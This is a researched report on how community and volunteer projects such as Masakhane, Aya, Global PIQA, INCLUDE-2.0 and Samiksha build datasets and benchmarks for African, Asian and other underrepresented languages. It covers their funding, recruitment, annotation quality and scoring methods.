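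An annotator could get through about 200 sentences an hour. If three people each annotated the same 10,000 sentences, a typical number for the larger languages, their pay would total about $1,500, not counting the coordinator. Writing 10,000 good test questions would cost far more. Marking names in existing text is a cheap way to involve native speakers, but they don't choose what the text is about.

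In this well-known African dataset, the text for nine languages came from news published in those languages. The other 11, more than half of the total, did not have enough, so native speakers labelled news articles that people had translated from English and French. The team knew that translationese might be a problem but reported no serious cases.

When annotators disagreed, the coordinator went through the cases with them. In Nigerian Pidgin this raised agreement from 0.65 to 0.97, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Most of the published agreement figures are very high, but they were measured after these discussions, so they don't show how often annotators agreed on their own. Software then flagged likely mistakes for an optional further review, which the teams completed for only ten of the 20 languages. The project set aside a fifth of the sentences in each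 language as a test and released the full dataset on GitHub, along with code and trained models.

### Why IrokoBench uses translation

In 2024, most tests in African languages covered tasks like finding names in news stories, which measured little of what a chatbot could do, while tests in English covered mathematics, reasoning and school subjects. Many of the people who had made MasakhaNER worked on IrokoBench to fill this gap, using professional translations of English tests. Adelani and colleagues concede that questions written in African languages would have been better. They chose translation because it let them compare models on the same questions in every language. Machine translation would have been cheaper, but it was too poor in many of the languages.

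GPT-4o, the best model in the comparison, averaged 59% in the African languages, compared with 78% in French and 87% in English. On the MMLU questions, it scored 77% in Swahili but only 34% in Ewe, and guessing would score 25%. Some of the gap may come from uneven translations.

For the reasoning test, translators put sentences from XNLI into Wolof and Kinyarwanda. XNLI's English sources include the American magazine *Slate* and material about the September 11 attacks. The drawback is that nobody in the project wrote a question about life in Senegal or Rwanda.

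Using professionals also narrowed the choice of languages. IrokoBench has no Nilo-Saharan language, and the team attributes such gaps to a lack of contacts with professional translators or a limited budget. Both versions of MasakhaNER had included Luo, a Nilo-Saharan language with about four million speakers, because volunteers were available.

The Lingala data for the reasoning test looks faulty. Guessing would score 33% on this test, and all five models with published scores for each language got between 32% and 34% in Lingala. One of them was GPT-4o, which answered 61% of the MMLU questions correctly in the same language. Translating the Lingala sentences into English did not raise the scores. The models probably understood the sentences, and the labels may have been matched with the wrong pairs. This is an easy mistake in a translated test, where the labels come from the English file.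 Coordinators had reviewed the translations, and an automatic quality check gave Lingala low scores. But it also gave low scores to Twi and Wolof, and the team concluded that the checking software could not handle these languages.

### From joining to applying

Masakhane needed funding long before it could fund others. The backers it lists in Ars Electronica's *Masakhane* include Google, the German development agency GIZ and the Lacuna Fund, which the Rockefeller Foundation, Google.org and Canada's International Development Research Centre set up to pay for datasets. A loose network of volunteers can't easily sign a grant agreement. TechawkNG's *Lacuna Fund projects supporting NLP technologies across Africa set to receive funding* (2021) lists two grants Lacuna announced that year, one for entity recognition and one for translating scientific writing, under Knowledge 4 All (K4A), an organisation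 that did administrative work for Masakhane.

The Kenya-based Masakhane African Languages Hub, which grew out of the community, now awards grants itself. In *The value of inclusion of African Languages in AI*, its director, Chair (2026), says the Hub aims to collect data in 50 languages and develop benchmarks in up to 100. In January 2026 the Hub asked for proposals for the 50-language datasets. In the same call, it also offered to fund studies of how existing models perform in everyday African settings, according to TechTrendsKE's *Masakhane Hub Issues Call for Proposals*.

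In May it opened a larger programme, LINGUA Africa, with Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, the Gates Foundation and Google.org. Nonprofits, universities and startups could apply, alone or together, for $50,000 to $250,000, according to HapaKenya's *Masakhane launches LINGUA Africa to fund African language AI* (2026). They could also ask for computing credits. More than 800 applications came in from 64 countries, and the Hub named 26 winners, about 3% of applications, at the 2026 Deep Learning Indaba in Lagos, according to Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026). Masakhane had once used the Indaba to recruit anyone who was interested.

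The 26 winning projects listed in Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* will work on more than 50 languages, counting sign languages and several dialects of Hausa. Of the lead organisations, 21 are in Africa, three in the United States, one in France and one in the United Arab Emirates. Swahili appears in five projects and Chichewa in at least four, while Tjwao and Doma, two much smaller languages, share one project with Tonga. LINGUA Africa mainly funds work other than tests, and most of the projects will collect speech or build services for patients, farmers or pupils. Benchmarks were eligible for funding, but none of the project titles mentions one. Some projects will no doubt hold back part of their data for testing, as MasakhaNER did.

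Distributing money changes who makes the decisions. In 2020 a member who wanted a benchmark in Dendi could make one, but an applicant in 2026 needed an organisation, a proposal by 15 June and a project that fitted one of three categories. Microsoft thanks the Gates Foundation, Google.org and Masakhane for their help with the selection, which suggests the funders had a say in it. The speakers who record or label the data will mostly deal with the winning organisations, so the Hub will have less direct contact with them than a MasakhaNER coordinator had. But a clinic or a newsroom can now pay for work that a volunteer would have had to do in the evenings.

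### Masakhane as a broker

Outside projects also come to Masakhane when they need speakers. INCLUDE-2.0, the successor to the INCLUDE exam collection, found contributors through the network, and Google paid for a question-answering dataset in ten African languages. In an interview for the AI Now Institute's *Linguistic Diversity* (2026), Chair said that when government officials asked how to build up language data, the Hub could show them that Masakhane members in their country were already doing it.

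This saves an outside project months of searching, but a member's agreement may not be enough. Chair said data collectors may need approval from a chief or village headman, and that in some places social norms keep women from taking part. Some communities don't want anyone to digitise their language. Younger people may be keen to see it digitised because this connects them to their families, while their elders refuse. Chair thinks a refusal should be respected and recorded, but admits to not knowing who owns a language and can permit its use.

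### Criticism from members

Marivate (2026), who co-wrote the 2020 paper, argues in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* that researchers can now produce models much faster than qualified speakers can check them. A small pool of multilingual academics does too much of the annotation, and communities often give their labour without fair pay or any control over the resulting models. Volunteers in long projects get tired and leave, and those who stay may be disproportionately people with good internet connections or members of the diaspora. Marivate presents this as a critical review informed by experience in the field, and doesn't measure how many volunteers leave or how much work each person does.

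Masakhane's datasets share many authors. David Adelani is first author of both MasakhaNER papers and of IrokoBench. IrokoBench has 27 authors, 13 of whom had also worked on at least one version of MasakhaNER. Several of the others had worked on Masakhane projects too, including Salomon Kabongo, who co-wrote the 2020 paper. The network depends heavily on a core of experienced members, and every outside project that finds contributors through Masakhane may be drawing on the same people's time.

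The other worry is foreign money. All three of LINGUA Africa's outside backers are American, and two belong to companies that sell AI. In the AI Now interview, Chair advised people to "follow the money" behind the sudden interest in African languages, because technology companies now see a market where they used to see none. Chair wants African companies to invest as well, so that African speakers get useful tools from the work instead of only supplying data. Marivate has similarly received gifts from Google.org, OpenAI, Meta and NVIDIA, as well as support from a South African bank.

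Neither of them proposes refusing the money. Marivate worries that grants end, and the suggested alternatives are endowments, long-term finance from development banks, and agreements under which companies that use a community's data share their revenue with it. The Hub already faces this problem and is working with the Lacuna Fund to find out where the datasets from earlier grants are and how to keep them available.

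## How Aya ran an open call for prompt writers

Masakhane's members largely decide for themselves what to work on, whereas Cohere, a Canadian developer of AI models, chose the task for Aya's volunteers in advance. Cohere ran the project through its research lab, Cohere For AI (now Cohere Labs), and anyone fluent in a language could log in to a website and start. The lab wanted to train a model to follow instructions in 101 languages, so it needed examples of prompts paired with good answers. Between June and December 2023, volunteers produced about 204,000 such pairs in 65 languages.

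Nearly all of these pairs are training data. Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024), in *Aya Dataset*, describe the whole project and explain how 1,750 of the pairs became a test. (Shivalika Singh, the first author, also led the work on Global MMLU.)

### The call and the ambassadors

The idea for Aya came from Cohere For AI's online community of independent researchers in January 2023, according to the lab's *The Aya Movement at a glance*. In June the lab published an open call for volunteers who were fluent in languages other than English and did not need to know anything about AI. Cohere For AI (2023) wanted "everyday citizens, teachers, linguists and lifelong learners".

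*An inspiring open science journey to remember* (2024), a blog post by the project's Sinhala ambassador, describes how the ambassador got involved after seeing a message on the chat service Discord in May. Knowing the language seemed to be enough, so the ambassador filled in a form. In June, the ambassador received an email with further requests, including a weekly meeting and help telling other Sinhala speakers about the project.

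Aya had 84 of these Language Ambassadors over its lifetime, and they had to have native fluency. They recruited contributors, helped choose source material and reported problems with the data. Six Regional Leads oversaw them. The lab found these leads among people already active in its own projects or in other open research. A weekly meeting introduced newcomers to the website with examples of good and bad work, and ended with everyone submitting a few contributions. Local groups, including a Rotaract club at the University of Moratuwa in Sri Lanka, hosted events or publicized the project.

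The requirements were looser for ordinary contributors than for ambassadors. Contributors could work in any language they read and wrote comfortably, and nobody tested them. The login was the biggest obstacle to joining, because the site at first accepted only Discord accounts, which few people have in some countries. When the organisers added Google accounts, registrations jumped in several countries that had barely taken part. The site also worked on phones, which 46% of users relied on.

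### One contribution, from login to release

One published pair has a question in Igbo about how people celebrate the New Yam Festival. According to the answer, the festival marks the end of the farming season and begins with thanksgiving, followed by feasting and music. The pair's writer would have followed roughly these steps.

New users signed in and filled in a short form about their country, age, gender, languages and dialects. After choosing a language such as Igbo, they could write a new prompt and answer. In the guidelines, the organisers asked for a clear request and a correct answer, in full sentences and without spelling mistakes or AI-generated text. Contributors chose their own topics, and the organisers encouraged them to draw on the history, literature and customs of their region.

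In a step the project called re-annotation, another Igbo speaker then gave the pair a thumbs up or down and could edit either half. A third contributor saw the old and new versions, with the editor's name, and rated the change from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better). If the rating was below 5, this reviewer could edit the text again.

Contributors could also edit existing prompts and answers. The organisers had loaded the site with about a million machine-translated pairs from 19 public datasets, partly to show newcomers what a prompt and answer look like. The Sinhala ambassador was pleased to find Sinhala prompts there, but then realised that most of them made little sense. Only 7,757 of the translated pairs ended up in the dataset in edited form.

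When collection ended, the organisers released every original pair in any language that had at least 50 contributions. They also released edited versions that differed from the earlier version by at least five characters. They would therefore have released the Igbo pair even if every reviewer had disliked it. Peer review in Aya produced better versions and affected people's scores, but it did not filter out bad originals. Singh and colleagues concede that they cannot guarantee every entry was checked.

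One person, for example, made 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Arabic without understanding the format. The contributions were pieces of text followed by their continuations, with no instruction. Singh and colleagues think some entries like these probably remain in the dataset.

The release rule also affects the total of 204,114 pairs, which consists of 138,844 originals, 43,641 edited versions of those originals, and 21,629 edited pairs from other sources. More than a fifth of the pairs are therefore improved versions of other pairs in the dataset.

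### Points and the Aya Score

Contributors earned two points for each original prompt-and-answer pair they wrote. They earned up to three points for working on someone else's pair, with one for rating it, one for editing the prompt and one for editing the answer. A public leaderboard showed daily, weekly and overall rankings, and a Discord bot announced the daily top ten.

Points of this kind reward quantity, so halfway through the project the organisers added a measure that took account of quality:

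Aya Score = (Q − 3) × E + A × C

E is the number of edits a person made, and Q is the average rating, from 1 to 5, that other contributors gave those edits. C is the number of original pairs the person wrote, and A is the share of thumbs up among those that were rated. If Q is below 3, the first term counts as zero.

Someone who writes 100 originals with 80% approval and makes 50 edits with an average rating of 4 scores 130, with 80 points from the originals and 50 from the edits. If the edits had averaged 3, which means "no noticeable difference", they would have earned nothing. Quantity still matters a great deal, since 1,000 originals that half the reviewers dislike score 500, while 400 originals that everyone likes score 400.

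The organisers also wanted longer answers. Many of the preloaded pairs had one-word answers, which are of little use for training a model to write in a language, so the organisers urged contributors in the guidelines to turn them into sentences or paragraphs. Editing made answers 25% longer on average, and 40% longer where an Aya volunteer had written the original. The length of answers relative to their prompts still varied widely between languages. Yoruba answers were on average about 26 times as long as their prompts, while Japanese answers were shorter than theirs.

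After the Aya Score was introduced, people contributed more and wrote longer answers. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the score, but the score was not the only change. At the end of September, the Sinhala group noticed it was working too slowly, set targets of 4,000 originals and 5,000 edits, and passed both within three months. If other groups made a similar push, some of the extra contributions would have come without the score.

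Longer answers are not necessarily better. The correlation between the length of a prompt-and-answer pair and its approval rate was 0.27, so length explains only about 7% of the variation. Even some of that may reflect guidelines that told reviewers to favour full answers. In a test, a long reference answer can be a drawback, because a program can't easily check a reply against a paragraph.

### Who contributed, and how unevenly

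Aya is usually said to have had 2,997 contributors in 119 countries, which is the number of people who registered. The released data has an average of about 25 annotators per language across 65 languages, or roughly 1,600 in total, with anyone who worked in two languages counted twice. So at most a little over half of the registered users wrote or edited anything in the dataset.

India had the most registered users, with 346, while Bulgaria and Kuwait had one each. About 68% of users were men, and more than two-thirds were between 18 and 35. A dataset written mainly by young men with internet access will probably underrepresent what older people and women in the same places would ask.

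Contributions vary even more by language than by country. Malagasy, spoken in Madagascar, has 14,597 pairs, more than any other language, while Kurdish has 79. English accounts for only 2%. Half of the languages had 15 annotators or fewer, and five or fewer people did all the work in 12 of them. Zulu and Sindhi each had a single volunteer, so the data in each of those languages reflects one person's interests, spelling and opinions.

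Asian languages received 59% of the contributions and African languages 27%. Languages from Europe, Latin America and everywhere else made up less than 14% combined, although 42 of the 101 target languages were European. Europe had two Regional Leads while Africa and Asia had one each, so a shortage of organisers doesn't explain the low European share. Singh and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that people may volunteer more readily when existing technology serves their language badly. This fits the low European share, but they say it needs more research.

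More than a third of the target languages received fewer than 50 contributions. Wolof was not a target language, but it reached 50 because enough of its speakers wanted to take part.

Annotators contributed on five days on average, usually soon after joining, and only a small fraction stayed for the whole project. But Cohere For AI lists 24 people who earned at least 5,000 points each, the equivalent of 2,500 original pairs. The 35 keen volunteers who began working on Burmese withdrew when civil war broke out in Myanmar. The Armenian ambassador also had to leave because of a conflict, and power cuts ended some volunteers' video calls early.

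### The Aya Evaluation Suite

Training pairs show a model what a good answer looks like, but a test prompt is useful only if the model hasn't already learned from it. The organisers therefore had to set aside some of the volunteers' pairs. They combined these with translated prompts to make the Aya Evaluation Suite, which has three parts.

| Part | Who wrote or checked the prompts | Languages | Prompts |
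|---|---|---|---|
| Natively written | Volunteers wrote them | English, Portuguese, Simplified Chinese, Standard Arabic, Telugu, Turkish, Yoruba | 1,750 (250 each) |
| Machine-translated | A program translated them from English, with no correction | 101 languages, or 114 counting dialects | 22,800 (200 per language or dialect) |
| Corrected translations | Paid annotators corrected the machine's version | Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian, Serbian, Spanish | 1,200 (200 each) |

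Natively written prompts make up about 7% of the suite. Because each prompt used for testing left one fewer pair for training, the organisers considered only languages with at least 2,000 original prompts. They picked seven that differed in script, language family and resource level, and drew 250 prompts at random from each.

The threshold alone does not explain why the test has only seven languages. Sinhala was left out, although by the ambassador's account it had more than 4,000 original prompts, twice the minimum. Setting aside 250 for the test would have used about 6% of them. The organisers evidently wanted a small, varied sample, which makes sense for a project meant mainly to train a model. As a result, volunteers in 58 languages wrote prompts but got no natively written test in return.

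Even the native part includes work by non-native speakers. Of the 130 people who contributed in English, 95 did so in their second language.

The translated prompts come from Dolly, a set of 15,000 prompts and answers that employees of the American software company Databricks wrote. Reviewers went through 500 of the prompts and removed any that depended on local knowledge, such as a question about why American football is called football. The 200 they kept include "Is art useless?" and a request for a paragraph on why nobody should own both a cat and a bird.

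Another prompt was a question about which is a species of fish, bleak or weary. The bleak is a fish, but the Spanish machine translation gave the options as "discouraged" and "tired". Annotators changed at least 41% of the prompts in each of the six languages they corrected, and 86.5% in Russian. They changed almost as many in French, but the edits were much smaller. Nobody corrected the translations into the other 95 languages, and machine translation is worse in many of them. Singh and colleagues recommend using the uncorrected part only alongside one of the other two parts.

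All three parts ask for open-ended replies, such as a plan or a short essay, so a program can't check them against an accepted answer. Singh and colleagues advise having people judge the replies. Human judging makes the suite expensive to use, especially in languages where qualified judges are hard to find.

### What the host supplied and decided

Cohere gave the project support that a volunteer network would have struggled to match. It led the work, supplied computing power and hired the annotators who corrected the translations. Cohere For AI names 55 people who worked on the public release, which included a launch event and a short documentary. The project also released the code for its annotation website, so another group can run a similar project without building its own site.

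The company's plans also shaped the work. Volunteers wrote prompt-answer pairs because the lab was training a model to follow instructions. The 101 target languages were those of mT5, the Google model the lab started from. The lab aimed to release everything in early 2024, and a daily Discord message counted down the days left for collection.

Contributors had real influence within these limits. They argued with the coordinators about which varieties were languages and which were dialects, and the organisers added Arabic dialects that speakers were eager to work on. The Telugu ambassador told a newspaper that the group had included as many Sathakams as it could find, which are poems in a traditional genre that chatbots hardly covered. But anyone who thought a language needed something other than prompts had to organise it separately. For instance, the Malagasy ambassador planned events in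 2024 where people would use the Aya data to build voice apps for speakers who cannot read.

The volunteers were unpaid and also had little control over how much their writing counted in the first model, Aya 101. Cohere For AI reported that the model's training mixture had 203 million examples, so the volunteers' pairs made up about 0.1% of it. The developers could give those pairs extra weight. Most of the other examples were machine-translated or generated in other ways.

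Some of that other material relied on volunteers, who wrote templates. A template is a sentence with a gap, such as a request to summarise an article, and a program then filled the gap with thousands of existing articles. *Aya Model* (2024) reports that these templates yielded 18.9 million training samples in 51 languages.

The lab released the dataset under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone, including Cohere's competitors, use it, even for commercial purposes. The open licence keeps the data available to the communities that wrote it, but neither they nor the lab can decide who else uses it.

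### Looking back

Published reflections on Aya are mostly positive and come mostly from people who stayed to the end. The Sinhala ambassador found it inspiring to watch people of different ages and levels of experience work together. The ambassador was also surprised at how well Aya 101 followed instructions in Sinhala, but added that Sinhala models had a long way to go. Some contributors worked with their grandparents. Nobody seems to have asked the many people who registered and did little or nothing, and their accounts might differ.

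The organisers were proud of the project's scale but acknowledged difficulties. They had not foreseen how much endurance it would take, and they found that volunteers understood "prompt" and "completion" differently despite regularly being given examples. The site also had no way to correct a pair filed under the wrong language. In Axios' *New AI polyglot launched to help fill massive language gap in field* (2024), Sara Hooker, who led the lab, said the biggest goal was for Aya's networks to start their own projects.

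Cohere has helped with some community projects around Aya. Plushcap's *Expedition Aya*, a summary of a Cohere blog post, describes a six-week challenge in which 176 researchers formed 28 teams. Another community project, AfriAya, aims to cover 25 African languages and adapt an Aya model that handles images, according to Plushcap's *How a Community Effort is Teaching AI to See Africa’s Richness*. Aya also produced a separate set of harmful prompts for safety work. Cohere Labs' research community now has 4,500 members from 150 countries.

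### From Aya 101 to Tiny Aya

Volunteers did the writing in 2023, but for the next generation of models, Aya Expanse, they judged and publicised what the model wrote. Aya Expanse covers 23 languages, far fewer than Aya 101, and is meant to handle them better. Its developers generated answers with a pool of other AI models and trained it on the best ones. Before the launch, the lab invited 110 ambassadors to try the model in their languages and tell their communities about it.

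In February 2026 the lab released Tiny Aya, a model with 3.35 billion parameters that covers 70 languages (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, *Tiny Aya*, 2026). Diana Abagyan had been the Russian ambassador for the first Aya project, so the open call led at least one volunteer to a place on a later research team.

Tiny Aya is small enough to run on a phone, which could matter to many of the people who wrote prompts on their phones. BetaKit's *From Amharic to Zulu* lists three regional versions, one for Africa and West Asia, one for South Asia, and one for Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. Cohere argues that separate versions can learn more of each region's language and culture than a single model can.

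The licence terms have become stricter, however. Willison (2024) noted in *13th February 2024* that the first Aya model and its data both came out under the Apache licence. Vultr's *Tiny Aya Base* lists the new model's licence as CC-BY-NC-4.0, which forbids commercial use. A start-up in Colombo can therefore build a product on what Sinhala volunteers wrote in 2023, but it would need Cohere's permission to sell one based on Tiny Aya.

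## How native speakers write the items

Aya volunteers had to supply only a prompt and one good answer. A benchmark also needs a way to tell good replies from bad ones, which for a multiple-choice question means writing plausible wrong answers. Someone also has to decide what the questions should be about. Researchers can do this work themselves in their own languages, collect questions that local examiners have already written, or ask a community what is worth testing and pay speakers to write the questions.

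### Writing from scratch

*Global PIQA* was announced in late June 2025 and gave contributors until 15 September. Its contributors, most of them NLP researchers, now come from over 65 countries, and the current version covers 141 language varieties across its natively written and translated parts. For the native part, *Global PIQA* asked each group for at least 100 items, which the organisers thought was few enough not to put anyone off but enough to make a group think hard about its questions.

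The items followed the format of PIQA, an English test of physical common sense, but groups could not submit translations of PIQA itself. Each item had two solutions. The right one had to depend on the physical properties of some object, and an average native speaker had to be likely to know it. The organisers wanted the two solutions to be as alike as possible, with one clearly right and the other clearly wrong but not absurd. For instance, a question about making tea might offer two methods that differ only in when the milk goes in. The suggested subjects included food, customs, religions, literature and everyday objects.

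Many groups sent in questions that had little to do with physical properties, so the organisers widened the scope to common sense in general. A question could then be about good manners or the location of a famous monument.

Of the 146 groups, 29 took ideas from sources such as recipe blogs, DIY pages, question forums and how-to books in their languages. Many groups worked through a list of topics such as food, clothing and transport. One group spent a month adapting sentences that family and friends had said in conversation, and another read its drafts aloud to parents and grandparents to check whether they sounded natural. A few groups submitted the same items in several languages or dialects, including one that covered eight dialects of Arabic, so a small number of questions in the native part were probably first written in a different language or dialect from the one they appear in.

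### Drafting with a language model

Of the 146 groups, 128 drafted their items without a language model. Sixteen filtered and edited a model's drafts. Five used a model only for topic ideas. These figures add up to more than 146, so some of the five must also be among the 128.

The model drafts needed heavy filtering. Two of the 16 groups reported what share they kept, 14.6% and 22.0%. At those rates, a group needs about 685 or 455 drafts to get 100 items, and a native speaker has to read every one. That may well take longer than writing 100 questions from scratch. Groups also had to word their instructions carefully to stop the models from producing easy, generic questions. A Tamil group found the drafts "consistently inadequate", and an Azerbaijani group threw all of its drafts away. Most of this work dates from the summer of 2025, and newer models may write better questions.

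Even then, there would be reason for caution, because a model is unlikely to write a good question about a custom missing from its training data. A test made largely from model drafts would therefore tend to miss the gaps in models' knowledge that a test of local knowledge should reveal. Some projects rule out such help altogether. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) describes an extended version of BLEnD, a test of everyday life in different countries, whose writers could use neither language models nor search engines.

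### From 31,000 submissions to 100 items per variety

The groups submitted about 31,000 items to Global PIQA. One of the lead researchers, a native English speaker, read them in machine translation and dropped about 2,000. These included abstract logic puzzles, obscure historical facts and questions that looked too easy, such as whether heating water makes it hot or cold. If this left a language with fewer than 100 items, the organisers worked with its contributors to reach 100.

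The remaining 29,100 items were very unevenly spread. Hindi and Yoruba had about 1,400 each, while many varieties had barely more than 100. To get an equal number for each variety, the organisers took the following steps, skipping any that would have left fewer than 100 items:

1. They removed items that repeated another item's prompt, 60 in all.
2. They removed about 1,600 items whose two solutions differed in length by more than roughly 25 English characters. Some models tend to give longer text a lower probability, so they could favour a solution just because it was short.
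3. They removed about 1,200 items that shared more than half of their less common words with another item.
4. They drew 100 items, taking culturally specific ones first. Within the culturally specific and the general items, they took those drafted without a language model first.

The last step raised the share of culturally specific items from 41% to 60% and cut the share of model-drafted items from 9.6% to 4.1%. The number of culturally specific items still varies by language variety, from all 100 in Amharic, Tamil and Moroccan Arabic to eight in Croatian, six in Sundanese and three in Canadian French. The organisers took culturally specific items first, so contributors in those last three varieties had supplied very few.

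The label is also looser than it sounds. The researcher who applied it counted an item if it described a holiday, tradition or saying, if the answer would probably vary by region, if it contained a word with no good English equivalent, or if its contributor had marked it as culturally specific. A city name or a common ingredient such as rice was not enough. When a machine translation was too poor to follow, the researcher tended to count the item, although the team rechecked 18 languages after speakers had corrected the English. The organisers concede that people can answer many of these items without knowing the custom or object mentioned. For example, a question might name a local dish but only test whether someone knows that hot oil spits.

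Someone reading a translation decided which questions were too easy, which is a weakness because a question that looks trivial in English may depend on a distinction that matters in the original language. The alternative was to let each group judge its own items, but the groups evidently had very different ideas of what to include.

An earlier version of the benchmark used data from people at institutions on a US sanctions list. Major publication venues then clarified that their policies ruled out peer review for work with such co-authors, so the organisers rebuilt the benchmark without these contributions.

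### Keeping the questions the same

Because native questions are not equally hard in every language, Global PIQA also has a translated part. The two English speakers who wrote it took ideas from older tests of common sense and from native items that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.5 had got wrong. Most of their questions are about objects and how they behave, and others test counting or a sense of time and space. They wrote complete questions, whereas some native items are unfinished sentences that the model has to complete. Unfinished sentences are hard to translate because word order differs between languages. A missing verb, for example, may belong at the end of the sentence in one language and at the beginning in another.

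BLEnD uses the same questions everywhere but collects local answers. Native speakers in the original set of countries wrote questions such as what time people in their region usually have dinner. The organisers told them to avoid yes/no questions, purely factual questions, and questions that invite stereotypes, such as who does the housework. For 17 more language-region pairs, teams then translated these questions or changed the country. For example, a question about the most common snack for American schoolchildren became one about Australian schoolchildren.

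Five speakers who had spent at least half their lives in the region then answered each question. In the multiple-choice version, the most common answer is the correct one, and the other options reflect different countries or regions. This is a clever way to get plausible wrong answers, because each would be sensible somewhere else. But five people are a small sample for deciding what a whole country's children eat, and two matching answers can settle the question if the other three all differ. The speakers in the added regions also had no say in the questions. As Ousidhoum and colleagues note, a Bulgarian might be asked about the Mid-Autumn Festival and could only mark the question as not applicable.

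### Collecting exams

Examiners in many countries write multiple-choice questions every year, complete with plausible wrong answers. For *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) gathered more than 220,000 such questions in 91 languages from 86 countries. The questions come from school and university exams and from tests for professional certificates and licences, including driving and marine licences.

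Contributors found the exams, and software extracted the questions. A native speaker then compared each question with the original and corrected any mistakes. The speaker also removed questions that relied on a picture or table, added the passage if a question referred to one, and recorded the language, subject, country and school level, if there was one. About 78% of the collection is new. The rest comes from existing public tests in languages that already had many of them.

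Recording the country matters because speakers of one language may live under different laws. The Spanish questions come from 20 countries, and the right answer to a question about speed limits may differ among them. The collection also has 32 African languages, including 13 from Nigeria.

The collection's contents depend on which exams people could find. Persian has 24,102 questions, while Slovak has 130 and Esan, a Nigerian language, has 152. Language and linguistics is the largest subject, with 28,000 questions, and geography has only 133. Language questions may be so common because many schools teach smaller languages as a subject but don't teach other subjects in them, so the only exams in those languages are about the language itself.

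### Four kinds of regional knowledge

An exam in Swahili may test algebra, Kenyan law or a coastal wedding song. A single score would not separate these, so Romanou and colleagues sorted the questions into four types.

| Type | What the answer depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Region-agnostic | Nothing local | How a drug acts on the body |
| Region-conditional | Which country's or authority's rules apply | The speed limit on a motorway |
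| Region-anchored | A fact about one place that international sources record | The capital of a country |
| Region-embedded | A fact about one place found mainly in local sources | The name of a traditional instrument |

GPT-5.5 sorted the questions by type and had to check the types in a fixed order. It first checked whether the answer would change under another country's rules. A question about the voting age in Kenya is therefore region-conditional, even though it names a single country and has a single right answer. If local rules made no difference, the model checked whether the question was about universal knowledge, such as mathematics or anatomy. It then checked whether widely available sources, such as English reference works, would contain the answer. It labeled all remaining questions region-embedded.

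To check how reliable the labels were, two people sorted 100 of the questions themselves, working from English translations. They agreed on 76. GPT-5.5's labels matched a person's 79.5% of the time on average, about as often as the two people agreed with each other.

The distinction between anchored and embedded knowledge is still shaky because it depends on GPT-5.5's estimate of what English sources contain. If GPT-5.5 labels facts as embedded because it doesn't recognise them, models will do worse on embedded facts partly because of how the facts were sorted. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent measure of how well documented a fact is.

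GPT-5.5 also translated every question into English, which helps explain wrong answers. A model that fails a question in Yoruba but gets it right in English probably has trouble with Yoruba. If it fails in both languages, it may not know the fact. Nobody checked all the translations, though, so some failures in English may come from bad translations.

Using exams also means accepting the examiners' answers. Some questions are about disputed events or religious and political positions, and a model scores a point only if it agrees with the authority that set the exam. Romanou and colleagues say a right answer to such a question shows that a model matches a particular regional view, not that the view is correct. Readers can easily miss this distinction in an average over thousands of questions.

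### Letting a community decide what to test

An exam covers what an authority thinks people should know, which may have little to do with what people would ask a chatbot. Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, started with the users instead. Their project, Samiksha, tests health chatbots in India. Three organisations ran the pilot between June and August 2025: Microsoft Research India; the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which wants the public to have more say over AI; and Karya, which offers paid digital work to people with few opportunities.

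The researchers first interviewed representatives of five Indian health organisations, four of which already ran chatbots. The representatives described what people ask and what makes a reply good or bad, and two organisations, with their users' consent, shared real questions. The researchers sorted their interview notes into 15 topics and merged these into eight themes, including maternal health, chronic illness and care for older relatives. They then wrote sample questions for each theme in Indian English. In one, a person with low blood pressure asks whether it is safe to fast for Shivratri, a Hindu festival.

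Karya recruited 15 people to write the questions, five each for Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Each wrote about 50 in their own language, spread evenly across the themes, and could skip any topic. They were asked to imagine talking to a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, and to include realistic details but nothing personal. Together they wrote 810 questions. They also translated questions from the health organisations' chatbot records and added local context, which produced another 780. The researchers tested models only on the 810 written from scratch.

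One Kannada question begins ಸೊಳ್ಳೆ ಕಡಿತದಿಂದ ನನಗೆ ಡೆಂಗ್ಯೂ ಬಂದಿದೆ ("I got dengue from a mosquito bite"). The writer adds that some people have said eating papaya leaves helps, then asks ಅದು ನಿಜಾನಾ ಅಥವಾ ಸುಳ್ಳಾ ("is this true or false?"), using spoken forms that would not appear in a textbook. Another Kannada question uses the everyday name for diabetes, ಸಕ್ಕರೆ ಕಾಯಿಲೆ (literally "sugar disease"), where someone translating a medical exam would probably choose the formal term.

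### Scoring without an answer key

Samiksha's questions have no accepted answers. Medical experts would have needed a lot of time to write the answers, and the researchers thought many of the questions had no single right one. For example, one woman writes that everyone is telling her to have a second child. She had her first by caesarean, hopes for a normal delivery this time, and wants to know what problems to expect and how to prepare.

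The researchers turned the health organisations' advice into four criteria. A reply should be clear and fluent, helpful and relevant, accurate, and complete without being wordy. Twenty-three native speakers, 12 of whom had also written questions, marked each reply "yes", "somewhat" or "no" on each criterion and explained every choice in a voice note. They also picked the reply they preferred from each pair they were shown, with no guidance on what to prefer.

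The accuracy criterion is the weakest of the four. The raters used their general knowledge to judge whether a reply seemed trustworthy, and most people have some mistaken beliefs about medicine. A rater who believes papaya leaves treat dengue might give full marks to a chatbot that recommends them. Samiksha can show whether people find a reply clear and useful, but a clinic would still need a doctor to check whether it is safe.

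The community's control also had limits. The health organisations supplied the topics and the ideas about quality, but the researchers decided how to group them and how to word the criteria. The 15 writers were aged 19 to 36, all but one had a university education, and all used chatbots regularly. Many of the health organisations work with poor or rural people, who were not well represented among the writers. Because people under 40 wrote the questions about caring for the elderly, those questions are more likely to reflect a relative's worries than an old person's.

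### Samiksha after the pilot

The project has since grown to 11 languages and six domains. CIP's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* reports more than 25,000 questions and over 100,000 human ratings, while Karya and Microsoft both put the number of questions at more than 20,000. The method is much the same as in the health pilot. Civil-society groups describe what people in each field might ask, and Karya's workers write the questions. The scoring criteria are also nearly the same, which suggests that the new groups influenced the topics more than the scoring.

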